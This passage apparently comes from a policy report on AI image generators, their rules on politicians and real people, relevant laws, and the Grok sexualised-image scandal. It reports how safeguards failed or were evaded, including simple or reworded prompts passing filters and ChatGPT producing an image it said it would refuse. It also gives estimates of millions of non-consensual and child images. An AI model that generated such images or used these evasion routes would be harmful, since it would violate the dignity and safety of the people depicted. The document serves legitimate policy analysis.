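Testers also count attempts differently. NewsGuard counted what Nano Banana Pro made on its first attempt. CCDH tried each prompt once, then made up to five attempts with altered wording, and recorded a failure if any attempt produced a convincing picture. Suppose a service lets through one attempt in five. On a single attempt it fails 20% of the time, but over five independent attempts the probability of at least one failure is

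$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

ChatGPT's score in CCDH's test depended on whether altered prompts were counted. It produced no realistic pictures in the first round, so its 28% overall failure rate came entirely from those prompts.

A single attempt is closer to what a casual user experiences, and several attempts are closer to what a determined forger would do. Because the two tests used different methods, the gap between CCDH's 41% and NewsGuard's 100% doesn't show that image services have become more than twice as permissive.

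### Allowed or missed

Testers, like ordinary users, can't easily tell a permitted picture from one that a filter missed. Nano Banana Pro's score of 30 out of 30 could mean that Google decided to let the tool draw public figures and hold users responsible for what they do with the pictures, or that it wanted to block such pictures and failed. Chomnalez and Rubinson found no published Google rule against depicting public figures. The company's general policy forbids misleading claims made "in order to deceive", so whether a picture breaks it depends on the user's purpose.

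Refusals are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's rules in October 2025 generally allowed pictures of adult public figures, yet ChatGPT refused to depict about half of those on the Tow Center's list. Some of those people may have opted out, or the safeguards may have blocked a protest scene as too sensitive.

CORRECTIV recorded one case that is easier to interpret. ChatGPT wrote that it couldn't help make a graphic that imitated a real news brand and presented an unsupported claim as fact, but the picture appeared anyway. The chat model had treated the request as out of bounds, so the picture was probably delivered because of a failure rather than by choice.

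Services can also change a request without telling the user. *T2I Content Moderation 2024*, which tracked three services during the 2024 US election campaign, found that OpenAI blocked some prompts but rewrote others to remove elected officials' names before DALL·E 3 generated the images. The user might then get a picture of a generic politician. A tester who counts refusals would record that as compliance, while one who looks for the politician's face would record it as a successful safeguard.

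Testers could learn more by pairing each false claim with a true one about the same subject. A service that drew a politician at a real protest but refused to draw the same politician at an invented one would be applying some check on truth, while a service that refused both would be blocking the subject. Ye and colleagues asked their models to judge both true and false claims, but to draw only the false ones.

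## Why services allow different things

Companies' published rules do little to explain why one image service refuses what another draws, or to show whether a company meant its service to produce a given fake photo. Companies write use policies mainly for their customers, so that they can close the account of anyone who breaks them. The filters apply more detailed content rules, which companies mostly keep private.

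### The written rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) each cover both text and images. So does the policy of xAI, Grok's developer, which now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI (2026).

| Subject | OpenAI, effective November 20, 2026 | Google, last changed December 17, 2024 | xAI, effective August 14, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | No likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | No undisclosed impersonation "in order to deceive" | No defamation, "false light" or deceptive impersonation |
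| Sexual content | No "non-consensual intimate content" | No "sexually explicit content" | No undressing or pornographic pictures of real people |
| Violence | No use for "terrorism or violence" | No violence or "incitement of violence" | No promotion of "critically harming human life" |
| Elections | No campaigning or "election interference" | No misleading claims about democratic processes "in order to deceive" | No specific rule |

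OpenAI and Google apply different tests to a fake photo of a politician being arrested. OpenAI's rule depends on whether people could mistake the picture for a real one, so a realistic version probably breaks the rule even if the user meant it as a joke. Google's rule depends on the user's purpose, and the company may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic pictures.

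xAI's rule depends on what the picture does to the politician. "False light" is a term from US privacy law for publicly giving a misleading and highly offensive impression of someone, and a fake arrest is close to a textbook example. xAI also bans fabricated documents and evidence, which would cover the Brennan Center's fake government memo. On paper, then, xAI has one of the clearest bans on this kind of picture. Yet Grok drew what the testers wanted more often than its rivals in every comparison that included it. Whatever makes Grok permissive about politicians, it isn't the wording of this policy.

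Services also change what they draw without a matching change in their use policies. Gemini began drawing realistic public figures in October 2025, ten months after Google last edited its policy. In October 2026, OpenAI began drawing scenes of election fraud as cartoons. It also revised its usage policies that month, but its list of changes, which covers subjects such as child safety and the training of rival models, doesn't mention election pictures.

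The written rules are a better guide on sexual content. Google bans pornography whether or not the people in it are real. xAI's bans concern real people and children, and IBTimes UK quotes xAI's owner, Elon Musk, as saying that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do. OpenAI's general policy has no rule against consensual erotic pictures of adults, but when its image service launched in 2025, OpenAI aimed to block all erotic pictures.

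Midjourney bans images made "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election", according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. That wording may not be exact, because ConductAtlas's version of Google's policy doesn't match Google's own page. The rule does resemble OpenAI's ban on campaigning, though, and both would apply to an honest poster as well as a fake photo. A campaign volunteer who asks for a picture of a candidate shaking hands may be breaking the rules, but a filter can't easily distinguish that request from a student's request for the same picture for a school project, which the rules allow.

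Meta and Microsoft have shown their priorities more clearly through product decisions. When CORRECTIV asked Microsoft's Copilot for fake news posts, it made them with an AI label instead of refusing. Meta's most revealing decision was about whose face its image tool could use.

### The end of OpenAI's ban on public figures

Companies have tried four policies on real people's likenesses: refusing to draw public figures, drawing them unless they object, drawing only people who have agreed, and letting users work from anyone's public photos by default.

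OpenAI tried banning images of public figures in DALL·E 3 in 2023. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* cites concerns about misinformation and about depicting people without their consent. The company combined refusals, a blocklist, a filter on finished pictures and software that rewrote requests. The software changed a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii to one for "a political leader" doing the same.

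OpenAI tested the ban on 500 early-user requests that seemed especially likely to produce pictures of public figures. About 0.7% produced one. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the requests, and the image component refused another 29.0%. The remaining 36.5% produced pictures without a public figure. The ban mostly worked, though outside testers still found ways around the safeguards.

It also blocked harmless pictures. One of OpenAI's examples is a painting of the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey, which nobody would mistake for news. The software replaced James with an unnamed player.

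Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* why the company became more permissive in March 2025. Jang argues that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people create, partly because they are bad at predicting what that will be. After each launch, OpenAI's staff discovered uses they had never imagined, and some that seemed obvious in hindsight.

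Jang also thinks that companies focus too much on worst cases. OpenAI's staff would ask whether people really needed better tools for making memes when someone could use the same memes to hurt others. Jang came to see this question as flawed, because people shouldn't have to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical disasters. A ban also prevents jokes and lessons that people would otherwise have made, but this loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees them.

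Jang writes that the lines between news, satire and the interests of the person depicted are blurry for public figures. OpenAI didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to deserve protection, so it let anyone the model could depict opt out. Its system card for the launch mentions educational, historical, satirical and political speech as uses the change would allow.

Jang also argues that companies should separate harm from offence. An earlier version of the service refused to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy. Google combines the two in its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, where it says it aims to avoid "real-world harm or offense". That might help explain why Nano Banana 2 refused so many neutral prompts about race while GPT Image 2 refused almost none, though two words in a statement of goals are weak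 evidence.

I find it useful to separate two things that Jang's argument defends: drawing politicians, and drawing them realistically.

There is a strong case for letting image generators draw real people, because political satire needs a recognisable target and a ban on names blocks cartoons as well as hoaxes. The case for realistic pictures is weaker, because most satire works only if the audience knows it is a joke, and a cartoon can make that obvious. Some uses do call for realism, such as a history teacher's lifelike scene from before photography. But a company can restrict a picture's style without refusing its subject, as OpenAI did when it switched to cartoons for election fraud.

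OpenAI's staff also continued to decide much of what users could make. In the same release, they blocked imitations of living artists' styles, and they still decide what counts as too violent, hateful or erotic. Jang openly accepts some of this, for example by favouring stricter limits wherever children are involved.

### The burden of opting out

An opt-out helps only people who know it exists. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noted soon after the launch that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or to be unaware that they could. A politician who did opt out would have to do so again with every other company that offered an opt-out. Developers of open-weight models can't offer much of an opt-out.

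The written rules for uploaded photos were stricter. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) required a real person's explicit consent before a user edited a picture of them, but allowed users to generate a public figure from a name unless that person had opted out. Private individuals mostly appear through uploads, so the consent rule should protect them, but an image service can't tell whether a user who uploads a neighbour's photo has asked the neighbour.

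The person depicted may then have to find the picture and complain. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page lists using someone's image without consent as a violation, and Google has a form for reporting such use of the Gemini app. The person complaining must be at least 18, sign in with a personal Google account and take a selfie so that Google can check their identity. They must also upload the picture, and the form rejects it if Google's software classifies it as not made by Google's AI.

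Even a successful complaint does not remove the picture from the internet. Google may restrict the account of the user who made the picture, but removal requires a separate request, and Google doesn't update the complainant on its investigation. Some of these checks are reasonable, since without them anyone could file false complaints about other people's pictures, but they leave most of the work to someone who did nothing to cause the problem.

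Opting out also restricts satire, because a politician who does it to prevent fake arrest photos blocks fair cartoons as well. The more thoroughly a company honors these requests, the more control it gives powerful people over how others mock them. A rule against realistic fakes would protect the politician from the hoax but still allow the cartoons.

### Asking first

OpenAI tried an opt-in system with the cameos in Sora, which it launched on September 30, 2025. Users scanned their own faces to create cameos and chose whether to make them public, according to iAfrica. OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after losing a legal dispute with a company called Cameo.

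Requiring people to opt in puts the burden on the company and the user who wants the video. If a person does nothing, nobody should be able to depict them. But the system had gaps. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* says the launch policy left celebrities to opt out. That doesn't match the design of cameos or the Tow Center's test, in which Sora showed nobody who hadn't opted in, but it does suggest that the protection was unreliable in the app's first weeks.

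Dead people couldn't opt in, and OpenAI initially let Sora users depict many of them. MPR News (2025) reported that users had recreated the children's television host Fred Rogers, the rapper Tupac Shakur and the actor Robin Williams. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice complained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The company then let the estates of other historical figures opt out. *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) quotes the company's view that there are "strong free speech interests" in depicting such people.

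OpenAI also weakened the opt-in for living people. *Creating with Sora safely* announced that users could make videos from photos of family and friends after stating that those people had consented. This is weaker evidence of consent than a face scan, which is fairly good evidence that someone agreed to take part, because an uploader can tick a box without asking the people in the photo.

OpenAI ended the Sora app on April 26, 2026, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the end date for the developer interface. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to concentrate on fewer products, so the closure doesn't show that opt-in failed. But few politicians would volunteer for unflattering satire, so a strict opt-in rule would allow even less of it than an opt-out.

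### Not asking at all

By contrast, on July 7, 2026, Meta launched an image model called Muse Image with a feature that let people mention a public Instagram account in a prompt and generate pictures based on its photos. Bradbury (2026), in *Turn off this Meta setting before someone generates AI images of you*, explains that Meta had switched the feature on for public accounts and didn't notify people when someone used their photos. Account holders could turn it off in their settings, but this didn't remove pictures that others had already made. Bradbury wrote for Malwarebytes, which sells security software, but drew on Meta's own help pages for the description.

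This was technically also an opt-out, but Meta's feature worked for anyone with a public account, whereas OpenAI's model could draw people from their names only if they were well known. Users of other services could already save a stranger's photo and upload it. Meta removed that step by building the use of strangers' likenesses into its product.

The objections came quickly. The actor Hannah Einbinder urged people to turn the feature off, and AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) reported that the Australian MP Allegra Spender had done so. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, called anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. Meta withdrew the feature on July 10 and admitted it had "missed the mark", according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Muse Image itself remained available.

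Organised groups had also influenced Sora, whose policies OpenAI changed after studios, unions and talent agencies complained. These groups have lawyers, and journalists cover their complaints, while someone whose former classmate makes a humiliating picture of them has only the complaint form. Protections for actors may have improved so quickly partly because actors were able to demand them.

### Permissiveness as a selling point

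Companies also compete for users, and fewer refusals can make a product more attractive. The order of events fits this explanation. Grok was already drawing politicians freely in August 2024, OpenAI dropped its ban the following March, and Gemini became more permissive that October. But image models were also improving rapidly, and OpenAI released a much better one when it relaxed its rules. UTS cites a claim that ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour after that launch, but we can't tell from this how many came for pictures of politicians rather than for legible text and better drawing.

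The evidence is stronger for Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) says Grok was presented to the public as less restrained than its competitors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, describes Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode in the *S-1/A* for its 2026 share offering as features that give users "greater flexibility and control".

SpaceX then warns investors that these modes carry "heightened risks", including deceptive content and non-consensual or exploitative images. It says it could face lawsuits, a backlash from advertisers and removal from Apple's or Google's app store, and acknowledges that it has already lost access to some markets. So the company knew about the dangers when it decided to keep the modes.

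Another passage suggests why. SpaceX warns that new laws could force it to restrict or discontinue its "less constrained modes", and lists this among the changes that could hurt the AI business's results. The warning only makes sense if the company expects the modes to be worth something. It is weak evidence of how much, because companies list almost every conceivable problem in these documents to protect themselves if investors sue. SpaceX also set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses in general, only some of which might involve Grok, although IBTimes UK reported that the money was for liabilities tied to Grok.

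Commercial pressure can also make a company stricter. Meta presumably hoped that Muse Image's Instagram feature would be popular, but dropped it within three days when it became an embarrassment. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised pictures of women and children with Grok, xAI blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. xAI's January 2025 rules had a short clause against pornographic depictions of people, and the August 2026 version adds an explicit ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons".

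The profit motive can explain why a company might loosen its rules or tighten them, so the explanation is hard to test. It is most convincing where a company advertises its permissiveness, as xAI did with Spicy mode. It is much less convincing for Google, which sells advertising to cautious brands but whose image model still illustrated all 30 of NewsGuard's false claims.

Laws also affect what a service allows. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that X, the social network where many people use Grok, had geoblocked pictures of real people in bikinis and underwear. A geoblock applies only in chosen places, so the same company can set different limits in different countries.

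### Who has to obey the laws

A law can apply to the maker of an image service, the user who requests or shares a picture, or the platform where it appears. Many laws that people cite as limits on image generators apply to users and platforms instead.

| Law | Status | Whom it mainly binds |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, US | Signed May 19, 2025; removal duty since May 19, 2026 | People who publish intimate images; platforms |
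| AI Transparency Act, California | In effect since August 2, 2026 | Makers of large AI services |
| Two election-deepfake laws, California | Struck down in August 2025 | Platforms; people who share fakes |
| AI Act labelling duty, EU | Applies from August 2, 2026, with extra time for older systems | Makers; professional users |
| AI Act ban on undressing tools, EU | Agreed in May 2026, with a compliance date of December 2, 2026 | Makers and users of the tools |
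| Intimate-image offences, England and Wales | Sharing since January 2024; creating since February 2026 | Users |
| Likeness bill, Denmark | Proposed in 2025 | People who share imitations; platforms |
| NO FAKES Act, US | Bill, reintroduced in April 2025 | Makers of replicas and replica tools; platforms |

### Laws on intimate images

Lawmakers have restricted sexual pictures the most. The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, and it treats realistic AI fakes much like real photos. Platforms must remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. But the Act doesn't require an image service to refuse the original prompt, and it doesn't punish someone who makes a fake and never publishes or threatens to publish it. For most image services, the duty to remove pictures falls on another company. xAI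 is an exception, because Grok's pictures often appear on X, which has the same owner.

Older American laws fill some of the gaps. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, points out that people who knowingly prompt an AI system to produce child sexual abuse material can already be prosecuted, and so can those who publicly distribute legally obscene pictures. Operators that knowingly give substantial help may also be liable. People in the pictures may be able to sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or misuse of their likeness. FIRE generally opposes new restrictions on speech, so it has a reason to emphasise what existing law can do. A lawsuit is also little help to someone who can't afford a lawyer or identify the person responsible.

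The law in England and Wales applies earlier, to people who create an intimate fake of an adult without consent, or ask someone else to, even if they never share it. A user could therefore break the law by typing a request. The EU's planned ban targets the systems that make these pictures as well as the people who use them, so it gives developers the most direct legal reason to build strong filters for this kind of content.

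The law helps explain why the written rules of OpenAI, Google and xAI all forbid intimate pictures of real people, even though the companies disagree about fictional nudity. But it can't be the whole reason, since almost everyone considers these pictures abusive and OpenAI had safeguards against them before the Take It Down Act existed.

### Laws on labels and political fakes

Lawmakers have mostly required labels for political pictures. California's AI Transparency Act applies to image, video and audio services with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must embed hidden marks, offer users a visible label, and give the public a free tool for checking whether the service made a picture. The EU's AI Act requires makers to mark their output in a form that software can read. Organisations that publish deepfakes must also disclose that the pictures are artificial, though the duty is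 lighter for obvious art and satire. People using AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the disclosure duty.

An image service can obey both laws and still generate the arrest picture, because the laws affect only what people can find out about the picture later.

California tried to go further in 2024. One law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and another let people sue those who distributed it. A federal judge struck down both in August 2025, the first because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the second because it violated the First Amendment. Satire was central to the dispute, as the plaintiffs included a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris.

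American courts have long protected political satire. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a case about a crude parody advertisement featuring the preacher Jerry Falwell, the Supreme Court decided that public figures can't win damages for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact, made by someone who knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Nobody could reasonably have taken the Falwell parody as fact. A realistic fake arrest photo is different because many viewers might believe it, and its maker knows it is false. The maker could still argue that it was obviously a joke where they first posted it.

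In the United States, the First Amendment limits what the government can forbid but leaves private companies free to refuse almost any picture, so they have wide discretion over political scenes. OpenAI can draw a senator's arrest as a cartoon, Google can base its decision on the user's purpose, and xAI can let Grok draw a lifelike version. None of them is likely to break federal law just by generating the picture. This is probably why the services differ much more on politicians than on child abuse, where the law gives them no such choice.

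### Proposals for a right to one's own likeness

Some lawmakers want to protect people's likenesses whether or not a picture is sexual or political. Denmark's government proposed changing copyright law to give everyone a right over realistic imitations of their face, body and voice. The change would let people demand that platforms remove imitations they hadn't agreed to. The government originally planned for the law to take effect on March 31, 2026.

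In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. It would apply to people who make or distribute unauthorised replicas and to platforms that ignore valid complaints. A company could also be liable for a product designed primarily to make such replicas. That would seriously threaten an app built for face-swapping celebrities, but a general image service could argue that most of its users make other things.

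Either law would move the default closer to Sora's by requiring consent before someone uses a likeness. But both proposals make exceptions for satire and parody, so if the politician in the arrest photo objected, the platform or a court would still have to decide whether the picture qualified.

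## Sexualised images of real people: the record of services in use

Around New Year 2026, xAI's Grok produced huge numbers of sexualised pictures of women, and some of children, for almost anyone who asked, even though the company had a rule against pornographic pictures of real people. Many appeared as public replies on X, so outsiders could collect and count them, which is rarely possible with privately used tools. Grok is therefore the best-documented case of a permissive image model in wide use.

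### How Grok came to alter strangers' photos in public

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives a detailed history based on a five-month investigation. People could use Grok inside X, in a separate app and website, or by mentioning the @Grok account in a public conversation. Pictures made in the first two ways stayed private unless the user shared them, but the @Grok account posted its pictures where everyone in the conversation could see them.

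Starting in March 2025, the @Grok account could generate images, and about a month later it could also edit photos. In July, xAI introduced a model called Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photo. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

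People had therefore been able to alter a stranger's photo in public for about eight months before the scandal. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, describes a rise in requests to undress people throughout December. Then, on December 31, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The 14-fold jump was probably due more to publicity than to any new technical ability.

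xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it already had filters for both requests and finished pictures, including some that looked for words such as "child". The companies said that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. But AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked. Some users may well have disguised what they wanted, but there was little reason to bother if the plain version got through.

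Unlike most image services, X could also tell whether the account requesting an edit had posted the photo. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the data report behind the AI Forensics brief, found that 97.5% of replies mentioning @Grok were to someone else's post, though that figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions. X could have refused to change the clothes of anyone in a photo that another account had posted. This rule would have blocked some harmless jokes, such as putting a footballer in a rival team's shirt, but X wouldn't have had to infer anyone's intent.

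xAI didn't assess the privacy risks of the @Grok account separately, on the grounds that it only gave people another way to use existing features. The commissioner disagreed, because a picture posted under someone's photo does different harm from one that stays in a private chat. In its general assessment of Grok, xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

### Counting the pictures

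Three groups measured what the @Grok account was posting. The third was CCDH, the campaign group that had tested image services in 2024.

| | AI Forensics | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images examined | December 25 to January 1 | January 1 to 7 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images examined | About 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualised images of women | Sexual poses, revealing clothing and some other sexual content |
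| Share of images | 53% | 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | At least 1.8 million in nine days | About 3 million in 11 days |

All three relied on AI models to sort the images. Bouchaud examined 100 by hand and found the same proportions, and Conger and colleagues checked a selection of theirs.

CCDH's estimate comes from a simple extrapolation, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* sets out. The analysis classified 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled pictures as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Grok had posted about 4.6 million pictures over the 11 days, so each picture in the sample represented about 231:

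$$12{,}995 \times 231 \approx 3{,}000{,}000 \qquad 101 \times 231 \approx 23{,}300$$

This method is sound if the sample is random. The sampling error on the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children depends on far fewer pictures, so its 95% range is proportionally wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definitions affect its estimate of 3 million more than sampling error does. It counted people in swimwear, and it didn't examine the requests or original photos or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. If a woman asked Grok to put a sunset behind her own beach photo, the result could be included. The estimate therefore covers all sexualised images, and the number made without consent must be lower.

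The number of non-consensual images could be a little or a lot lower than CCDH's total for sexualised images. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, which sells AI detection, estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image per minute in the stream of pictures it watched on December 31. CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images per minute. But Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and it may have seen only a small part of what Grok posted.

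Bouchaud's data suggest that consent was uncommon. Users mostly mentioned Grok under other people's posts, and the most frequent words in their image requests included "her" and terms for clothing. Only 6% of the pictures showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

The number of pictures of children is especially uncertain. Bouchaud manually checked the pictures that software had judged to show someone aged 18 or under, and found 30 of young people in minimal attire. At that rate, 4.6 million pictures would include about 7,000 such pictures in 11 days, which would still be an appalling failure. CCDH's estimate was 23,000. The two groups covered different days and used different definitions, and teenagers' ages are hard to judge from their appearance. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the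 EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which treats CCDH's central estimate as a minimum and assumes that every picture would meet a legal definition.

### What the limits achieved

On January 8, X restricted image generation through the @Grok account to paying users. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that, on the same day, xAI stopped @Grok from fulfilling requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people. On January 14, X announced that the account would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

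AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to under 10% by January 13 and 14, so most of the drop seems to have come before the January 14 announcement.

The payment rule probably can't explain the fall in the share. Before the change, verified users had made 22% of the images, and afterwards they made virtually all of them. If they had carried on as before, the rule would have removed 78% of all images, but it would have left the sexualised share about the same unless subscribers had very different tastes from everyone else. The new filters are a better explanation. Together, the two measures could have reduced the number of such pictures to about

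$$0.22 \times \frac{0.10}{0.53} \approx 0.04$$

or 4% of the late-December level. This is a rough calculation, since subscribers may have changed their habits and some people may have subscribed just to keep using the tool.

X Corp. gave the commissioner a much less impressive figure, saying that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. X was presumably counting breaches of its own rules rather than people shown in underwear. The commissioner pointed out that X hadn't said how many violations there were before the cut.

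The fall may have had other causes too. A craze that took off on New Year's Eve might have faded anyway, and X was suspending accounts while regulators in several countries watched. AI Forensics compared only two short periods, so its figures can't separate these causes. They do show that @Grok could still run as an image service when people in minimal attire made up less than half of its output.

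The filters still seemed to depend heavily on particular words. Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The separate app and website were a bigger gap. The companies told the commissioner that they had extended the block to both on January 14. But AI Forensics could still make sexualised pictures of people with Grok on January 20, and Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still allowed sexual content two days later. Outside tests are better evidence here than the companies' own description of their safeguards.

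The private images may also have been worse. WIRED had reported in early January that people were using Grok Imagine to make far more explicit images and videos than those on X. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, though it isn't clear how typical those conversations were. xAI couldn't tell the commissioner how many harmful deepfakes its app had made, because it had no reliable way to count them.

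Problems continued after January. Reuters found that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A filter normally has to guess whether the subject consented, but here the users had told Grok. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools behind such images, cites an NBC News story about a letter describing Apple's threat to remove Grok from its App Store. In June, IBTimes UK reported that explicit AI-generated pictures of famous women were still on Grok's platform.

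By then, xAI had added more safeguards. It told the Canadian commissioner that it had improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of minors. It had also stopped non-paying users from generating pictures in the app's Imagine tab. In the June report, the commissioner welcomed these changes but concluded that the companies hadn't shown how well the changes worked.

### Whether blocking just moves the abuse elsewhere

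People who want these pictures can turn to open-weight models or undressing apps, so it may seem pointless for large services to block anything.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, identified almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict particular people. People make these by training an open-weight model, such as Flux or Stable Diffusion, on pictures of the target. Most of the models were on Civitai, a site for sharing models, and users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022.

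The researchers examined more than 2,000 of the models in detail and found that 96% targeted women. Some were celebrities, and others were Instagram users with few followers. The information attached to many models indicated that their makers intended them for sexual pictures. The hosting sites banned this in their terms but enforced the ban poorly.

It is hard to estimate from download counts how many abusive pictures people have made, because someone might download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of images. The average is about 430 downloads per model, which is still alarming if the model depicts someone's classmate.

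Undressing apps and websites require less skill, because the user only has to upload a photo. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that 50 members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in parliament. They found manipulated images that were still online for only eight members, all women, or about 3% of the women. For 22 members, they found pages that put a biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing tool. Many of the other results were leftover search entries for content that was gone or might never have existed.

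The one-in-six figure is therefore better evidence of how many women these sites target than of how many they depict. The search could also have missed pictures that weren't listed under a politician's name. Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, which large companies' filters don't affect.

Open-weight models and undressing sites were already available in December 2025, yet Grok's output still rose 14-fold in a matter of days, and a large part of it was sexualised. This suggests that the existing tools had not satisfied the demand. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work than still pictures, and the forum's content was probably more explicit than much of Grok's. But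 the difference between 43,000 videos collected over years and 1.8 million images in nine days still suggests that many of Grok's users had never used the specialist tools.

Using Grok took one short reply, with no software to install and no disreputable website to find. The picture also appeared under the woman's post, where she and her followers would see it. Someone who wanted to humiliate her with a picture from another tool would have to make it elsewhere and post it themselves, from an account that X could suspend.

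The counts of @Grok's images can't show how many people switched to another tool after January 8. If the 96% reduction calculated earlier is about right and other tools replaced half of the blocked pictures, the total would still fall by 48%. Blocking would be pointless only if nearly everyone switched, which seems unlikely because these people had shown little interest in the alternatives before.

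The easiest alternative was Grok's own app, which stayed open after X restricted the public account. If many people moved there, that is a good reason to apply the same limits to the app rather than remove them from X.

The objection is much stronger for determined abusers. Indicator describes Telegram users trading tips on making these images, and someone prepared to train a model on one woman's photos won't give up just because Grok refuses. Developers can try to make this harder, as Black Forest Labs did with its newer Flux models, but people who already have the older versions can keep using them.

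Stopping the rest would require action by other companies and by X itself. Shultz and colleagues recommend that app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars be required to check whom they serve, and that search engines remove every result for a site that authorities have seized. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the problem of AI-generated sexual images on X goes well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's research into it.

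### Harm to the people in the pictures

Sexualised pictures can hurt someone even if nobody is fooled, whereas a fake photo of a politician's arrest does most of its damage when people believe it. When the @Grok account posted a sexualised picture on X, anyone reading the conversation could see which account it came from, so a label saying that AI made it would have added no new information. This is one reason why provenance marks, which are useful against political fakes, do little for the victims of these images.

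The Canadian commissioner's report lists several serious risks: damage to a person's reputation, psychological harm, cyberbullying, lost employment, sextortion (blackmail using sexual images) and grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them. The report doesn't estimate how many of the people in Grok's pictures suffered these harms.

One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised image of herself, in a post that Conger and colleagues quote. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in November 2026 over pictures that she says Grok made from a photo she had posted. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her complaint, which is unproven. She says that X hid the pictures from her after she reported them but left them visible to everyone else, and that the police advised her to make her account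 private.

If her account is accurate, X's response made the problem harder for her to monitor, and following the police advice would have meant giving up a public audience. Some of the pictures allegedly removed her hijab, which she says targeted her religious identity. AI Forensics argues that laws limited to "sexually explicit" content can miss this kind of harm, since a picture can violate someone's dignity without showing nudity.

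Suing can bring further risks. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California let a group of women sue xAI under pseudonyms, finding it reasonable for them to fear threats and retaliation if they had to reveal their names. Some victims may never complain, because a complaint can draw more attention to the picture.

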